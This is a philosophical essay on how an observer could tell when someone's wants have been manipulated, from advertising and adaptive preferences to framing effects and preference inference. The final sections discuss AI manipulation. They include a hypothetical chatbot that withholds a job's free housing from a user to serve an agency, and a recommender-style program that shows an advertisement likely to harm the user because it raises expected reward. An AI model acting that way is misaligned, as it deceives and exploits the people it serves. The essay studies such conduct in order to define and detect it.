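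Galbraith thought we can't defend production by saying it satisfies wants if it also creates them. If demons filled a man with a passion for silk shirts one morning and chamber pots the next, Galbraith thought we should try to find him shirts and chamber pots, however strange the cause of his wants. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better to have fewer demons. Galbraith compared people who defend production this way to a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

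An observer could turn this into a test by asking whether a person would have had a want if nobody had promoted it. The test requires no view about what is good for her, but the economist Friedrich Hayek showed in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) why it would condemn far too much. He accepted that other people give us most of our wants but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He thought only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody wanted novels before people wrote them, and his own taste for Jane Austen didn't originate with him. Schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help.

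Galbraith could answer that he was only denying that satisfying a want counts as a benefit when the process that satisfies it also created it. Parfit's example of an addictive drug that gives no pleasure supports him. Novels are different because readers get more from them than relief from wanting to read. But an observer who relies on this difference is judging what people get from novels and silk shirts, not just where the wants came from.

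Hayek also granted that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with many others and consumers learn from their friends as well as from advertisements. This is a reasonable point about soap, but competition protects people only where the competitors encourage different wants. The lonely man lacked that protection because he heard from only one club. And if every advertiser encourages people to look for happiness in shops, a shopper who resists each advertiser may still absorb the shared message.

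### Arrington and Crisp

*Advertising and Behavior Control* (Arrington, 1982) develops Hayek's argument using Frankfurt's account of which desires are a person's own. Arrington imagines seeing a commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a hair dye, and suddenly wanting to look young again. The commercial caused this desire, but the desire is still his if he approves of having it. By contrast, he disowns his desire for a steak sauce whose commercials have drilled its name into his head. If he buys the sauce, he argues, advertising has violated his autonomy. He thinks such cases are exceptional, partly because he often buys the same product again "without regret or remorse".

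Arrington also argues that advertisers rarely create basic desires. They find people who already want youth or adventure and offer them a product that seems to provide it. Someone wants hair dye the way they want to catch the 9:15 bus, as a means to something they already wanted. He thinks controlling someone requires intending to bring about every condition for the behaviour that isn't already in place, as a brainwasher does, whereas advertisers and teachers depend on their audience's own inclinations.

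But manipulators usually depend on their targets' inclinations too. Iago couldn't have made Othello jealous if Othello hadn't loved Desdemona. Roger Crisp's reply, *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), gives a more extreme case, in which an evil genius puts electrodes in Crisp's brain and makes him dance a jig by linking dancing to his unconscious desire for power. Since the genius uses a desire Crisp already had, Arrington's definition seems to imply that the genius doesn't control him.

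Crisp distinguishes persuasive advertising from informative advertising. In his example of informative advertising, he reads about a clothes sale and buys a jacket for its colour and style. But Revlon advertised a cosmetic colour called Pongo Peach as an "adventure in paradise", and a woman who buys it because of an unconscious desire for adventure couldn't accept that as a good reason. She may say she wants to look good. Arrington had argued that such buyers want a feeling of adventure and really get one. Crisp answers that an advertisement openly telling people to buy a cosmetic if they felt adventurous would fail, although the same appeal might sell a mountain climbing course.

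He also rejects the evidence from repeat purchases, since people might keep buying a product because the advertising worked extremely well. Buying again without regret is a sign that a person approves after being influenced, and a skilful influencer produces that approval.

Crisp thinks most people have a second-order desire that others not manipulate them without their knowledge and for no good reason. They accept it from an actor as part of being entertained, but they would disown a desire that persuasive advertising had given them, even if they still felt it. This argument works only if we already know that the advertisement manipulated them, so it is circular in the way that Dworkin's account of autonomy turned out to be. Crisp adds that a person's claim not to mind may itself be evidence of profound manipulation. Perhaps it sometimes is, but if we always treat it that way, nothing a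 consumer tells us can count in the advertiser's favour.

Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* describes a related argument that Richard Lippke made in 1989. Lippke thought that advertising as a whole encourages people to accept a consumer's way of life uncritically. If so, a shopper's approval of her desire for a new car comes partly from the same source as the desire, so asking her whether she approves will reveal little. How much this matters in practice depends on how well advertising works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate its power. Even if advertisers rarely change what people want, an observer still needs a way to recognise when they do.

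### Sour grapes

People's wants can also change without anyone persuading them. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Utilitarians would find no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he can't have them. Elster calls a preference that has adjusted to the available options an adaptive preference.

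The fox is wrong about the grapes, so an observer could appeal to what he would want if he had tasted them. The case is harder if the fox makes no mistake about the grapes and simply stops wanting them.

Someone who controls people's options can take advantage of the same process, even though nobody is influencing the fox. Suppose a firm never promotes women above a certain grade, and after a few years most of the women there say they wouldn't want the senior jobs. The manager can truthfully tell an inspector that he isn't stopping them from doing anything they want to do. He hasn't lied to them or argued with them. If he was counting on them to lose interest, he seems to have manipulated them, but comparing what they want with what they do won't reveal it.

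Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) attributes the fault to covert influence, meaning that the preference has an explanation the person must be unaware of. The fox could hardly go on thinking that the grapes were sour if he realised that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Colburn contrasts him with people who deliberately change their own wants, which Elster calls character planning. A woman who has to move to the far north might set out to learn to enjoy winter. She knows why she is doing it, and knowing doesn't stop her from coming to enjoy it.

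An observer could draw this distinction without any theory of what is good for people. But suppose one woman at the firm has sincerely persuaded herself that senior jobs are dull, while another has noticed that the firm never promotes women and has trained herself not to care. Only the first has an adaptive preference in Colburn's sense, although the manager has treated them both alike. We can use the test to learn something about how each woman formed her preference, but much less about the manager.

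The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have adapted to severe poverty. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his claim that what seems feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may still be fairly content if she has learned to take pleasure in small mercies. Sen concluded that neither happiness nor the satisfaction of desires is a good measure of how well off she is.

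The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further and listed things every person should be able to do or be, such as having good health and adequate nourishment. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think they were entitled to something better. On the gap view, the programme is suspect, because it changed what the women wanted and nobody had interfered with them before. Most people would say the problem was their earlier acceptance of these conditions. Nussbaum can say so too, but only because she has a list of what people need.

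Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal should distinguish them from the irrational ones. A runner whose knees give out may come to prefer swimming. It would be strange to tell her that she still really wants to run, and she would be no better off if she still wanted to.

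Serene Khader makes a different objection. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2011 book, she thinks oppressed people often choose reasonably among the few options they have. In her view, their adaptive preferences are bad because they don't lead to flourishing lives, not because the people who hold them lack autonomy. Khader also objects to feminists such as Nussbaum, who she thinks portray women as mere victims of backward cultures.

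If Khader is right, an observer can't tell which adaptive preferences are a problem without knowing what flourishing is. Bruckner's approach avoids this requirement by relying on the person's own judgement. This helps in the runner's case, but less in the case of the women at the firm, because an employer who has changed what they want may also have changed how they judge it.

### Power without a grievance

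In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power is most effective when it prevents people from having grievances at all. Dahl had studied who gets their way in open disagreements, and Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had added that powerful people can keep a complaint from coming up for a decision. Lukes added a third dimension of power, which is shaping what people want and believe so that they accept their position. For example, they may be unable to imagine an alternative, or may think that God ordained the way things are.

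Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. A single company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, and Crenson thought its reputation for power had kept the issue from coming up, even though the company did very little. Lukes argued that this counts as power because people would presumably rather not breathe poison, as long as cleaner air doesn't mean losing their jobs.

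The usual objection is that an outsider has to know people's "real interests" to tell that somebody has shaped their wants against those interests. For example, if cleaner air would have closed some of the mills in Gary, a steelworker there could reasonably have preferred the smoke. An observer who assumed that the company had weakened his wish for clean air would be wrong about him.

Lukes suggested that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were relatively free of the power in question. Sometimes there is evidence of what they would choose. He pointed out that many low-caste Indians converted to other religions when they had the opportunity, which suggests that they hadn't fully accepted their place. But the missionaries who converted them were influencing them too. In the second edition of his book (2005), Lukes allowed that what counts as a real interest depends on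 the purposes and framework of whoever is giving the explanation.

Sometimes, perhaps often, people's wants haven't actually changed. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that subordinate people frequently pretend to accept their position because it is dangerous not to, and say something different among themselves. An observer they trusted enough to talk to in private would then find an ordinary gap between what they want and what they do, without needing a theory of their real interests.

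### Choosing to become someone else

People also make choices that they know will change what they want. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these "big decisions" in a 2006 article, and told a story about a man who was reluctant to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had theirs. Eventually he had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), adds that people can't know beforehand what such a life will be like for them. She imagines that you could become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say they love it and that you can't understand until you try. Their reports are sincere, but becoming a vampire may have changed what they enjoy. Paul suggests that you could instead choose based on whether you want to discover what your new life and preferences would be.

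A recruiter for a religious community could truthfully tell Priya that nearly everyone who joins is glad they did. Priya can't tell from this whether the life is good, because she would hear the same thing if the community were just effective at changing what its members want.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person facing such a choice should combine the values of her different selves, rather as a committee combines the opinions of its members. He allows people considerable freedom in how much weight they give to each. Suppose that Priya now rates her life as a lawyer at 8 and life in the community at 3. If she joins, she will come to rate them the other way round. Let w be the weight on her earlier self, between 0 and 1, so that her later self gets 1 − w:

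- Staying a lawyer scores 8w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 5w.
- Joining the community scores 3w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 5w.

The value of the change is the second score minus the first, which is 5 − 10w. Priya should join if w is less than one half and stay where she is if w is more than one half.

This sum includes nothing about the recruiter. He may have answered all her questions and told her to take a year to think about it, or he may have kept her awake for three nights while strangers told her that they loved her. If the ratings and the weight are the same, the result is the same. That isn't a fault in Pettigrew's theory, which is about how people should choose for themselves, not how to detect manipulation. But an observer who knows exactly what both selves value, and how to weigh them, still doesn't know whether anyone manipulated Priya.

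The observer could try to account for the recruiter's conduct by setting w at 0.4 if he was honest, which makes the change worth 1, and at 0.7 if he wasn't, which makes it worth −2. This gives the answers most people would want, but the observer has to decide whether he treated her properly before choosing the weight, so the result only reflects that decision.

A more thorough recruiter also scores better under this method. If he makes Priya so fervent that she comes to rate the community at 10 and her old life at 0, the change is worth 10(1 − w) − 5w, or 10 − 15w. That is positive until w reaches two thirds, when her earlier self has twice the weight of her later self.

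### Approval before and approval after

Asking Priya whether she approves of the change might be simpler, but her answer could depend on whether we ask before or after she joins.

Asking beforehand prevents the influencer from producing the approval along with the want. It also gives sensible results for many adults. Someone who hires a coach to make her enjoy running approves of the change before it happens. The lonely man, on the evening he met the secretary, would have been dismayed to learn that he would soon stop caring about his textbooks.

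Much good education would fail this test. A fourteen-year-old who thinks poetry is for fools doesn't want to become someone who likes it, but she comes to like it very much after her teacher makes her learn some poems by heart. A boy whose parents have taught him to despise the family next door may not want a teacher to change his mind. Small children have no opinion about what they should grow up to want, so their parents couldn't get their approval for influencing it.

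The girl may accept being at school without knowing what it will do to her, but this doesn't necessarily distinguish her from Priya, who may have accepted an invitation to a weekend of talks without knowing what they would do to her either.

If we instead ask people afterwards whether they approve of the influence, the girl who now likes poetry will say yes, and perhaps so will the boy who has made friends next door. But so will anyone who was successfully indoctrinated. Suppose two women join Priya's community after the same three sleepless nights. One leaves within a year and says the recruiter tricked her. The other stays for forty years and is still grateful to him when she dies. By this test, he manipulated only the woman who left, though he treated both the same way.

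Combining the two tests doesn't help. If a change is acceptable only when the person approves both before and after, the poetry teacher's influence still fails. If approval at either time is enough, the gratitude of the woman who stayed makes the change in her acceptable.

A better question is whether the person accepts how the change came about. Crisp distinguishes education from brainwashing in a similar way. A student can accept that her beliefs came from her education and still hold them, but Crisp thinks a victim of brainwashing couldn't keep her beliefs after accepting the true explanation of them. The girl can learn that her teacher began with the funny poems on purpose and still like poetry just as much. Priya may feel differently about the community when she finds out that the strangers who said they loved her were working from a script.

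A person may still want something after learning how someone made her want it. Crisp allows that people would probably go on craving ice cream after learning that a cinema's subliminal message had caused the craving, though they would resent what the cinema had done. So an observer has to ask whether the person accepts the method as well as whether she still has the desire.

Aylsworth applies Christman's historical account of autonomy to advertising. He thinks it is permissible for advertisers to manipulate someone's desires if she accepts, or would accept, the process they use. He mentions Andrew Sneddon's example of a benevolent neuroscientist who helps a woman keep to her plan of drinking more tea. But Aylsworth is distinguishing permissible manipulation from wrongful manipulation, so the neuroscientist may still be manipulating the woman even though she consents.

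The method can also cause a person to accept it, as it might for Beth. After ten years, Priya may know everything the recruiter did and believe that the sleepless nights cured her of pride.

Her earlier self may be a better judge of this. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish meta-preferences about which preferences to have from preferences about how those preferences change. They write about recommender systems, which can change what people like by changing what they watch and listen to, but the distinction is useful here too. Before Priya meets the recruiter, we could ask her whether she would let anyone change her mind by keeping her awake and giving her scripted compliments, whatever it led her to want. She would probably say no. The girl might grudgingly agree that a teacher may make her read things aloud, while insisting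 that she will never enjoy them.

This seems to be the most promising use of approval, because it distinguishes the recruiter from the teacher without a theory of what is good for the people they influence. The answers will vary from person to person. As Franklin and colleagues point out, some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. They might welcome a conversion that came after a night of singing, even if a pamphlet would never have converted them. The approach also works only for people who are old enough to have views about methods of influence, and only if nobody has already tampered with those views. If Priya's parents had raised her to think that exhaustion purifies the mind, she would have agreed to the three sleepless nights in advance.

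## Inferring a person's interests from their choices

If Priya's upbringing has shaped even her views about methods of influence, an observer may learn more by watching what she chooses than by asking what she would accept. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. When a woman takes tea although she could have had coffee, they say she has revealed a preference for tea. If a person's interests are simply her preferences, the observer needs no theory of autonomy or welfare. He can then infer what she prefers from her ordinary choices and check whether what she chose under somebody's influence differs.

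This works only if her ordinary choices are consistent with one another, and there is good evidence that people's choices often aren't.

### One operation, two descriptions

A well-known experiment resembles the case of the surgeon who says "survive" when she could have said "die". McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many patients live, and others read how many die. The table gives both versions, with deaths in brackets.

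| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 (10) | 100 (0) |
| Alive after one year | 68 (32) | 77 (23) |
| Alive after five years | 34 (66) | 22 (78) |

Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that 82% chose surgery over radiation when they read the survival figures and 56% did when they read the mortality figures. Macchi and Zulato's *Numbers do not add up!* (2021) gives 75% and 58% for the same experiment, which is a smaller fall. The wording affected experienced physicians at least as much as patients. Surgery also became more attractive when the experimenters named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at each date.

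The figures don't show that either answer is a mistake. Surgery kills ten people in a hundred almost at once, but after five years it has twelve more survivors than radiation. A man who badly wants to see his daughter married next spring might sensibly choose radiation.

Each person saw only one wording, so the study didn't record anyone changing their mind. But if the groups were alike, at least 26 people in every 100 (44 − 18) would choose surgery after reading the survival figures and radiation after reading the mortality figures. At least 38 (56 − 18) would choose surgery either way. An observer who sees a patient choose surgery after reading the survival figures can't tell whether she would also have chosen it after reading the mortality figures.

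Suppose he somehow finds out that one patient, Ruth, would switch. What does she prefer?

### A criterion that never overrules a choice

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008; final version 2009) offers a way to use choices like Ruth's without answering that question. On one reading of standard economics, choices matter because they reveal what a person wants. Bernheim and Rangel prefer to treat the choices themselves as the guide, whatever lies behind them.

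They describe each choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The letter d stands for what they call an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that someone judging the person's welfare doesn't treat as relevant. The wording of the options is an example, and so is the choice of default, so most of these conditions are what other writers call frames. Their criterion is then:

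- Option x is better for a person than option y if and only if she never chooses y in any situation (X, d) where both x and y are available.

Ruth chooses surgery when she reads the survival figures and radiation when she reads the mortality figures, so the criterion ranks neither treatment above the other for her. By this criterion, a surgeon who picks the survival figures to get her consent leads her to a treatment that is neither better nor worse for her than radiation.

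That may be the right answer about Ruth, and the criterion has advantages. If frames don't affect someone and her choices are otherwise orderly, it gives the same results as ordinary revealed preference. Under weak assumptions, its rankings never form a cycle. It can also still rank options that a person chooses between consistently. If Ruth would choose either treatment over going home untreated, however anyone described the options, the criterion ranks both treatments as better for her.

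But suppose a man frightens Ruth out of both treatments with true stories about patients who died. She has now chosen no treatment in one situation where surgery was available, so the criterion no longer ranks surgery above no treatment. By succeeding once, the man has removed the ranking that would have shown he led her to something worse. Bernheim and Rangel count it as a merit that the criterion never ranks another available option above the one a person chose in a situation that counts. But if every situation counts, then by this criterion nobody has ever manipulated anyone into a worse option.

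Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an observer to leave out some situations, such as those that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". This is sensible if the observer already knows which situations those are. If he leaves out the mortality figures, then by this criterion surgery is better for Ruth, and anyone who used those figures misled her. If he leaves out the survival figures instead, radiation is better for her and her surgeon misled her. The observer has to decide which wording misleads before he can use the criterion, but he wanted to use the criterion to find that out.

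The observer can't settle the matter just by asking Ruth which wording she would rather choose by. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer would be one more choice, made in a situation with its own wording. Counting it alongside the others can't produce a ranking that wasn't there before. The observer would need a reason to let it override them, and if he looks for that reason in a further choice between choices, he will need a reason to privilege that choice too, and so on without end. Frankfurt's account of higher-order desires ran into much the same regress.

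### Checking whether people understood

They also make a more promising suggestion, which is to leave out situations where evidence other than a person's choices shows that she misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left before crossing the road and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. They weren't choosing between the options they had, so their choice is a poor guide to what they prefer.

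Something similar may have happened in the lung-cancer experiment. Macchi and Zulato suspected that people were adding up the deaths. The mortality version gives 10 deaths during surgery, 32 within one year and 66 within five. The 66 already includes the others, but a reader who expects each number to be new information will count 108 deaths out of 100 patients. The same sum for radiation is 101, so radiation seems to kill fewer people in the long run when it actually kills more. This mistake is less likely with the survival figures, since the 34 people alive after five years are obviously among the 90 who survived the operation.

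They first repeated the original experiment with 150 students in Milan, and 81% chose surgery when given the survival figures, compared with 20% when given the mortality figures. They then tried a new wording on another group, with "22 more" deaths by one year and "34 more" by five. This time 73% chose surgery on the survival figures and 71% on the mortality figures, so the difference almost disappeared. In a third study, which used only mortality figures, 52% of those who read the original wording said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of those who read the new one. Of the people who chose radiation on the original wording, 45% mistakenly explained that it was better in the long term.

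On this evidence, an observer could discard the original mortality figures just by checking Ruth's arithmetic, without having any opinion about which treatment is better for her. If she then chooses surgery no matter how he words the remaining versions, the criterion ranks surgery above radiation for her, which resolves the dilemma in her case.

Macchi and Zulato call their explanation one of several possible ones, and it doesn't cover the surgeon who mentions a single number, since her patient has nothing to add up. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a drop in the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% makes a stronger impression than a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. If so, the patient has misunderstood nothing, and testing her understanding gives no grounds for discarding either wording.

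The observer also can't always rely on a neutral presentation. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, found that even after they controlled for framing, the amount of data they showed could change which treatment people preferred. Similarly, somebody has to decide whether Ruth sees three dates or six, and that decision may affect what she chooses.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

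In *Nudge* (2008), Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a standard that seems to avoid all this. They say that anyone who arranges other people's choices should try to make those people better off "as judged by themselves". An observer who adopts this standard relies on Ruth's judgment of what is good for her instead of his own.

It isn't clear which of Ruth's judgements should count, since she may be glad afterwards of whichever treatment she has, surgery or radiation. In a 2003 article, Sunstein and Thaler said that people sometimes make inferior choices, meaning choices they would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. This is a version of the informed-desire theory, so the Ruth who judges is not quite the Ruth the observer can talk to. Bernheim and Rangel make a milder complaint about proposals of this kind.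 They think that claims to improve on people's choices rest on assumptions, often unstated, about which choices are good guides to welfare, and they want those assumptions stated and justified.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that much of behavioural economics models a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts them. The economist's job is then to remove the distortions and recover the inner agent's preferences. The three object that psychology provides no evidence of such an agent. The mental processes that produce inconsistent choices also produce consistent ones, and there is no reason to assume that correcting all the errors would leave a complete set of preferences.

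Even with perfect attention, memory and willpower, Ruth would still feel hopeful when she thinks about the 90 and frightened when she thinks about the 10, and neither feeling is a mistake in reasoning. She may have no further preference to uncover. If so, nobody can lead her away from it, and there is nothing for the gap view to measure.

The criticism is weaker when a preference is simple and firm. The tourist who looks the wrong way would rather not be hit by a bus, whether or not he has a complete inner agent, so Sunstein and Thaler can still apply their standard to cases like his. But changing a frame is most likely to work on people who don't already know what they want, and an observer of manipulation will often have to judge cases involving those people.

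### Three explanations of one purchase

People's interests are hard to infer from their choices because those choices conflict. A theorem from AI research suggests that the inference would be hard even with a complete and consistent record of someone's choices. The theorem appears in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to work out what a person wants from what they do, so that it can help them get it.

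Sam buys headphones from a website when a countdown clock on the page shows that the offer is about to end, but not when there is no clock. Armstrong and Mindermann explain such behaviour in two parts. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number according to how much Sam wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and it includes all his biases and weaknesses. Together they produce his policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what he would do in every situation.

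The observer sees π, and has to work backwards to R. Here are three explanations that fit Sam exactly:

- He is rational. Whatever he does in a situation has a reward of 1 for him and the alternative has 0, and he picks the higher. He wants headphones when the clock is running and not otherwise.
- He is anti-rational. Whatever he does has a reward of −1 and the alternative has 0, and he always picks the lower. He hates buying headphones against the clock, which is why he does it.
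- He has no goal. Every action has a reward of 0, and his planner ignores rewards and produces the same behaviour regardless.

The anti-rational explanation comes from a method that works on any explanation. If we reverse all of a person's wants and also reverse the planner, so that it aims at the worst result instead of the best, the predicted behaviour stays the same. Any wants will fit Sam's behaviour, because for every reward function some planner would turn it into that behaviour.

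More observation won't help the observer choose between the explanations, because they all predict Sam's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows his whole policy, including what he would do on websites he will never visit.

Scientists are used to this. Endless absurd theories fit any set of data, and the usual remedy, Occam's razor, is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose that the shortest program for all of Sam's behaviour has a million lines. The argument then runs as follows:

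1. Anyone who has an explanation (p, R) can compute Sam's behaviour from it in a line or two, by applying the planner to the reward. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a million lines.
2. Each of the three explanations above takes only a few lines more than the behaviour itself. For the rational one, they say roughly "give 1 to whatever the program outputs and 0 to anything else, then pick the higher".
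3. The three are therefore about as simple as any explanation of Sam can be, and Occam's razor won't exclude them.
4. A realistic explanation has to specify what Sam wants and exactly how far each of his biases moves him in each situation. It is probably longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last step without claiming to prove it. In one of their examples, an experiment found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation of those people's choices would need numbers for the size of each effect, which would make it longer. But even if the realistic explanation were the shortest, its reversed version would be only a few lines longer, so simplicity could never give much reason to think that Sam wants something and not its opposite.

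The argument has a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the realistic explanation of Sam. The argument therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which reversing a sign or picking the highest number takes little code, and these have no generally accepted definition. The loophole doesn't seem serious, since whoever designed the invented language would already have to know the right explanation.

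### He wanted it, or the clock made him

An observer would probably hesitate between two ordinary explanations of Sam's purchase, and no sane one would conclude that he is anti-rational. The clock may have given Sam a real want, or awakened one he already had, and he acted on it sensibly. Or he may never have wanted the headphones, and the clock hurried him into buying them. The first explanation puts the clock's effect in the reward function, while the second, that he was manipulated, puts it in the planner. Both explanations fit every purchase he makes or would make.

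Armstrong and Mindermann discuss such cases in an appendix, where they worry about programs that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people love the product. They propose to measure this interference by regret, which is how far a person falls short of the best he could have done, judged by his own reward function. If the headphones are worth £20 to Sam and cost £50, buying them gives a regret of 30. If the clock made them worth £60 to him, buying them gives a regret of 0. An observer can therefore calculate Sam's regret exactly, but only after settling which reward function is his.

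Even then, the measure includes too much. As the paper acknowledges, the measure has no natural zero, so someone who merely fails to make Sam perfectly rational also counts as overriding his wants. A shopkeeper who says nothing while Sam talks himself into a bad purchase would count as overriding them, just as the designer of the clock does.

A program that serves people's wants may also exploit uncertainty about what those wants are. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to Sam's true wants being the ones he had before he saw an advertisement, and 1% to their being whatever he wants afterwards. Without the advertisement, he gets a value of 10. The advertisement would give him a craving so easy to satisfy that he gets 1,000 if the craving is what he truly wants, and 5 if it isn't. The expected value of showing it is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the program shows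 the advertisement despite a 99% probability that it harms him.

### What it takes to choose between them

People still judge each other's wants and weaknesses every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't have come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. An observer who makes some of them can infer much more about Sam's interests, so it helps to know what each one commits him to.

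He could start with an assumption about how people make mistakes. A common one is that they err at random, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If a smoker lights up on nine evenings out of ten, this assumption implies that smoking is better for the smoker than abstaining by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. That inference is reasonable if the smoker's mistakes are random. But if the smoker is trying to quit and gives in to the craving nearly every night, the method wrongly counts each of those nights as evidence that smoking is better for the smoker.

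Other researchers build particular biases into their models, such as giving too much weight to the present. If the smoker walks home the long way to avoid the tobacconist, such a model can treat the detour as a sign that he would rather not smoke. But this inference is only sound if he judges better when planning his route than when holding a cigarette. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people hold the opposite view, that we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it at a distance. The smoker's choices can't settle which view is right.

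The observer can also use what Sam says as evidence of his interests. If Sam says he didn't want the headphones and feels stupid, most of us would believe him. But talking is something Sam does, so his policy already covers it, and an anti-rational Sam would say the opposite of whatever helped him. The observer therefore has to assume that people generally try to report their wants and can do so. This is about as safe as such assumptions get when the question is simple and nobody is pressing for an answer, but it is less safe when the answer depends on how the observer asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and in the choice-blindness experiments, people defended choices they had never made.

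Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might reveal interests that their choices can't. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is behaving as if his is stronger, and she decides to call his bet. She may want his money and call because, given her cards, she thinks she will probably win. Or she may want Bob's affection and call because his confidence makes her think she will probably lose, which would flatter him. She makes the same call in both cases, but if we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether she looked at her cards and called because her chance of winning seemed high, or looked at Bob and called because it seemed low.

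This assumes that we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. In a program, a label such as "chance of winning" may be wrong, and a brain has no labels. This is less of a problem for the brain scans that Bernheim and Rangel would admit as evidence, because using them requires less knowledge of what each part of the brain does. To learn from a scan that a patient couldn't read a leaflet, a doctor needs to know which part of the brain handles vision, but not which part holds the patient's wishes.

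In practice, most people would find out what Alice wants by watching her on another evening, when she can see Bob's cards. They would find out what Sam wants by switching off the clock. He then doesn't buy the headphones, so he didn't want them. This is the gap view's method, and it assumes that the clock affects only how Sam pursues his wants, not the wants themselves. That is surely close to the truth for a clock, but it would be false for the lonely man, whose wants really had changed after a year at the bowls club.

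## Tests written for AI systems and for the law

A company can find out within a week whether a countdown clock sells more headphones. It then has to decide whether to keep the clock and can't wait for philosophers to agree on what manipulation is. Legislators who want to ban manipulation can't wait either, because they have to write down what the ban covers.

AI systems add a difficulty because they may manipulate people without anyone having meant them to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models learn from text in which people manipulate each other. Developers also train systems to increase clicks, viewing time or approval, and manipulation can increase all three. For example, a recommender system (a program that picks what a user sees next) might steer someone into a long video series that he finishes only because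 he has already watched so much of it.

Suppose Tonya asks a chatbot about a job in another city. An honest chatbot tells her that rents there have doubled, and she turns the job down. A second chatbot belongs to an agency that wants the job for another client. It also tells her about the rents, but withholds the fact that the job comes with free housing. A usable test should identify only the second chatbot as manipulative.

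### A deliberately broad definition

Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call a language agent's communication manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the agent, and the response has at least one of these causes:

- The agent has bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person has adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost if she doesn't do what it says.

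Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not require intention. It does require a benefit to the agent, a condition they include to separate systematic manipulation from error. An observer can look for that benefit in the objective that developers trained the agent to pursue, such as a higher reward.

The honest chatbot passes, since Tonya reasons calmly from a true fact. But the clause about benefit doesn't help clear it, because if its developers reward it for satisfied users, it benefits from good advice too. The silent chatbot fails only if Tonya's ignorance of the housing is a faulty mental state, and to decide that, we need to know whether housing matters to her.

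Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad. It covers graphic warnings about smoking, and perhaps also sad stories, jokes and plot twists, although they suggest that an agent could avoid some of these cases by making clear that it is providing entertainment. They would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it helps the person. That is sensible when the definition is used to flag behaviour for review, where a false positive wastes only a few minutes of somebody's time. The definition would work poorly as a training penalty, because a model that avoided everything it covers would be of little use to a novelist or a health agency.

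### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe four components that a definition of manipulation might use and ask how someone could measure each, but they don't offer a definition themselves.

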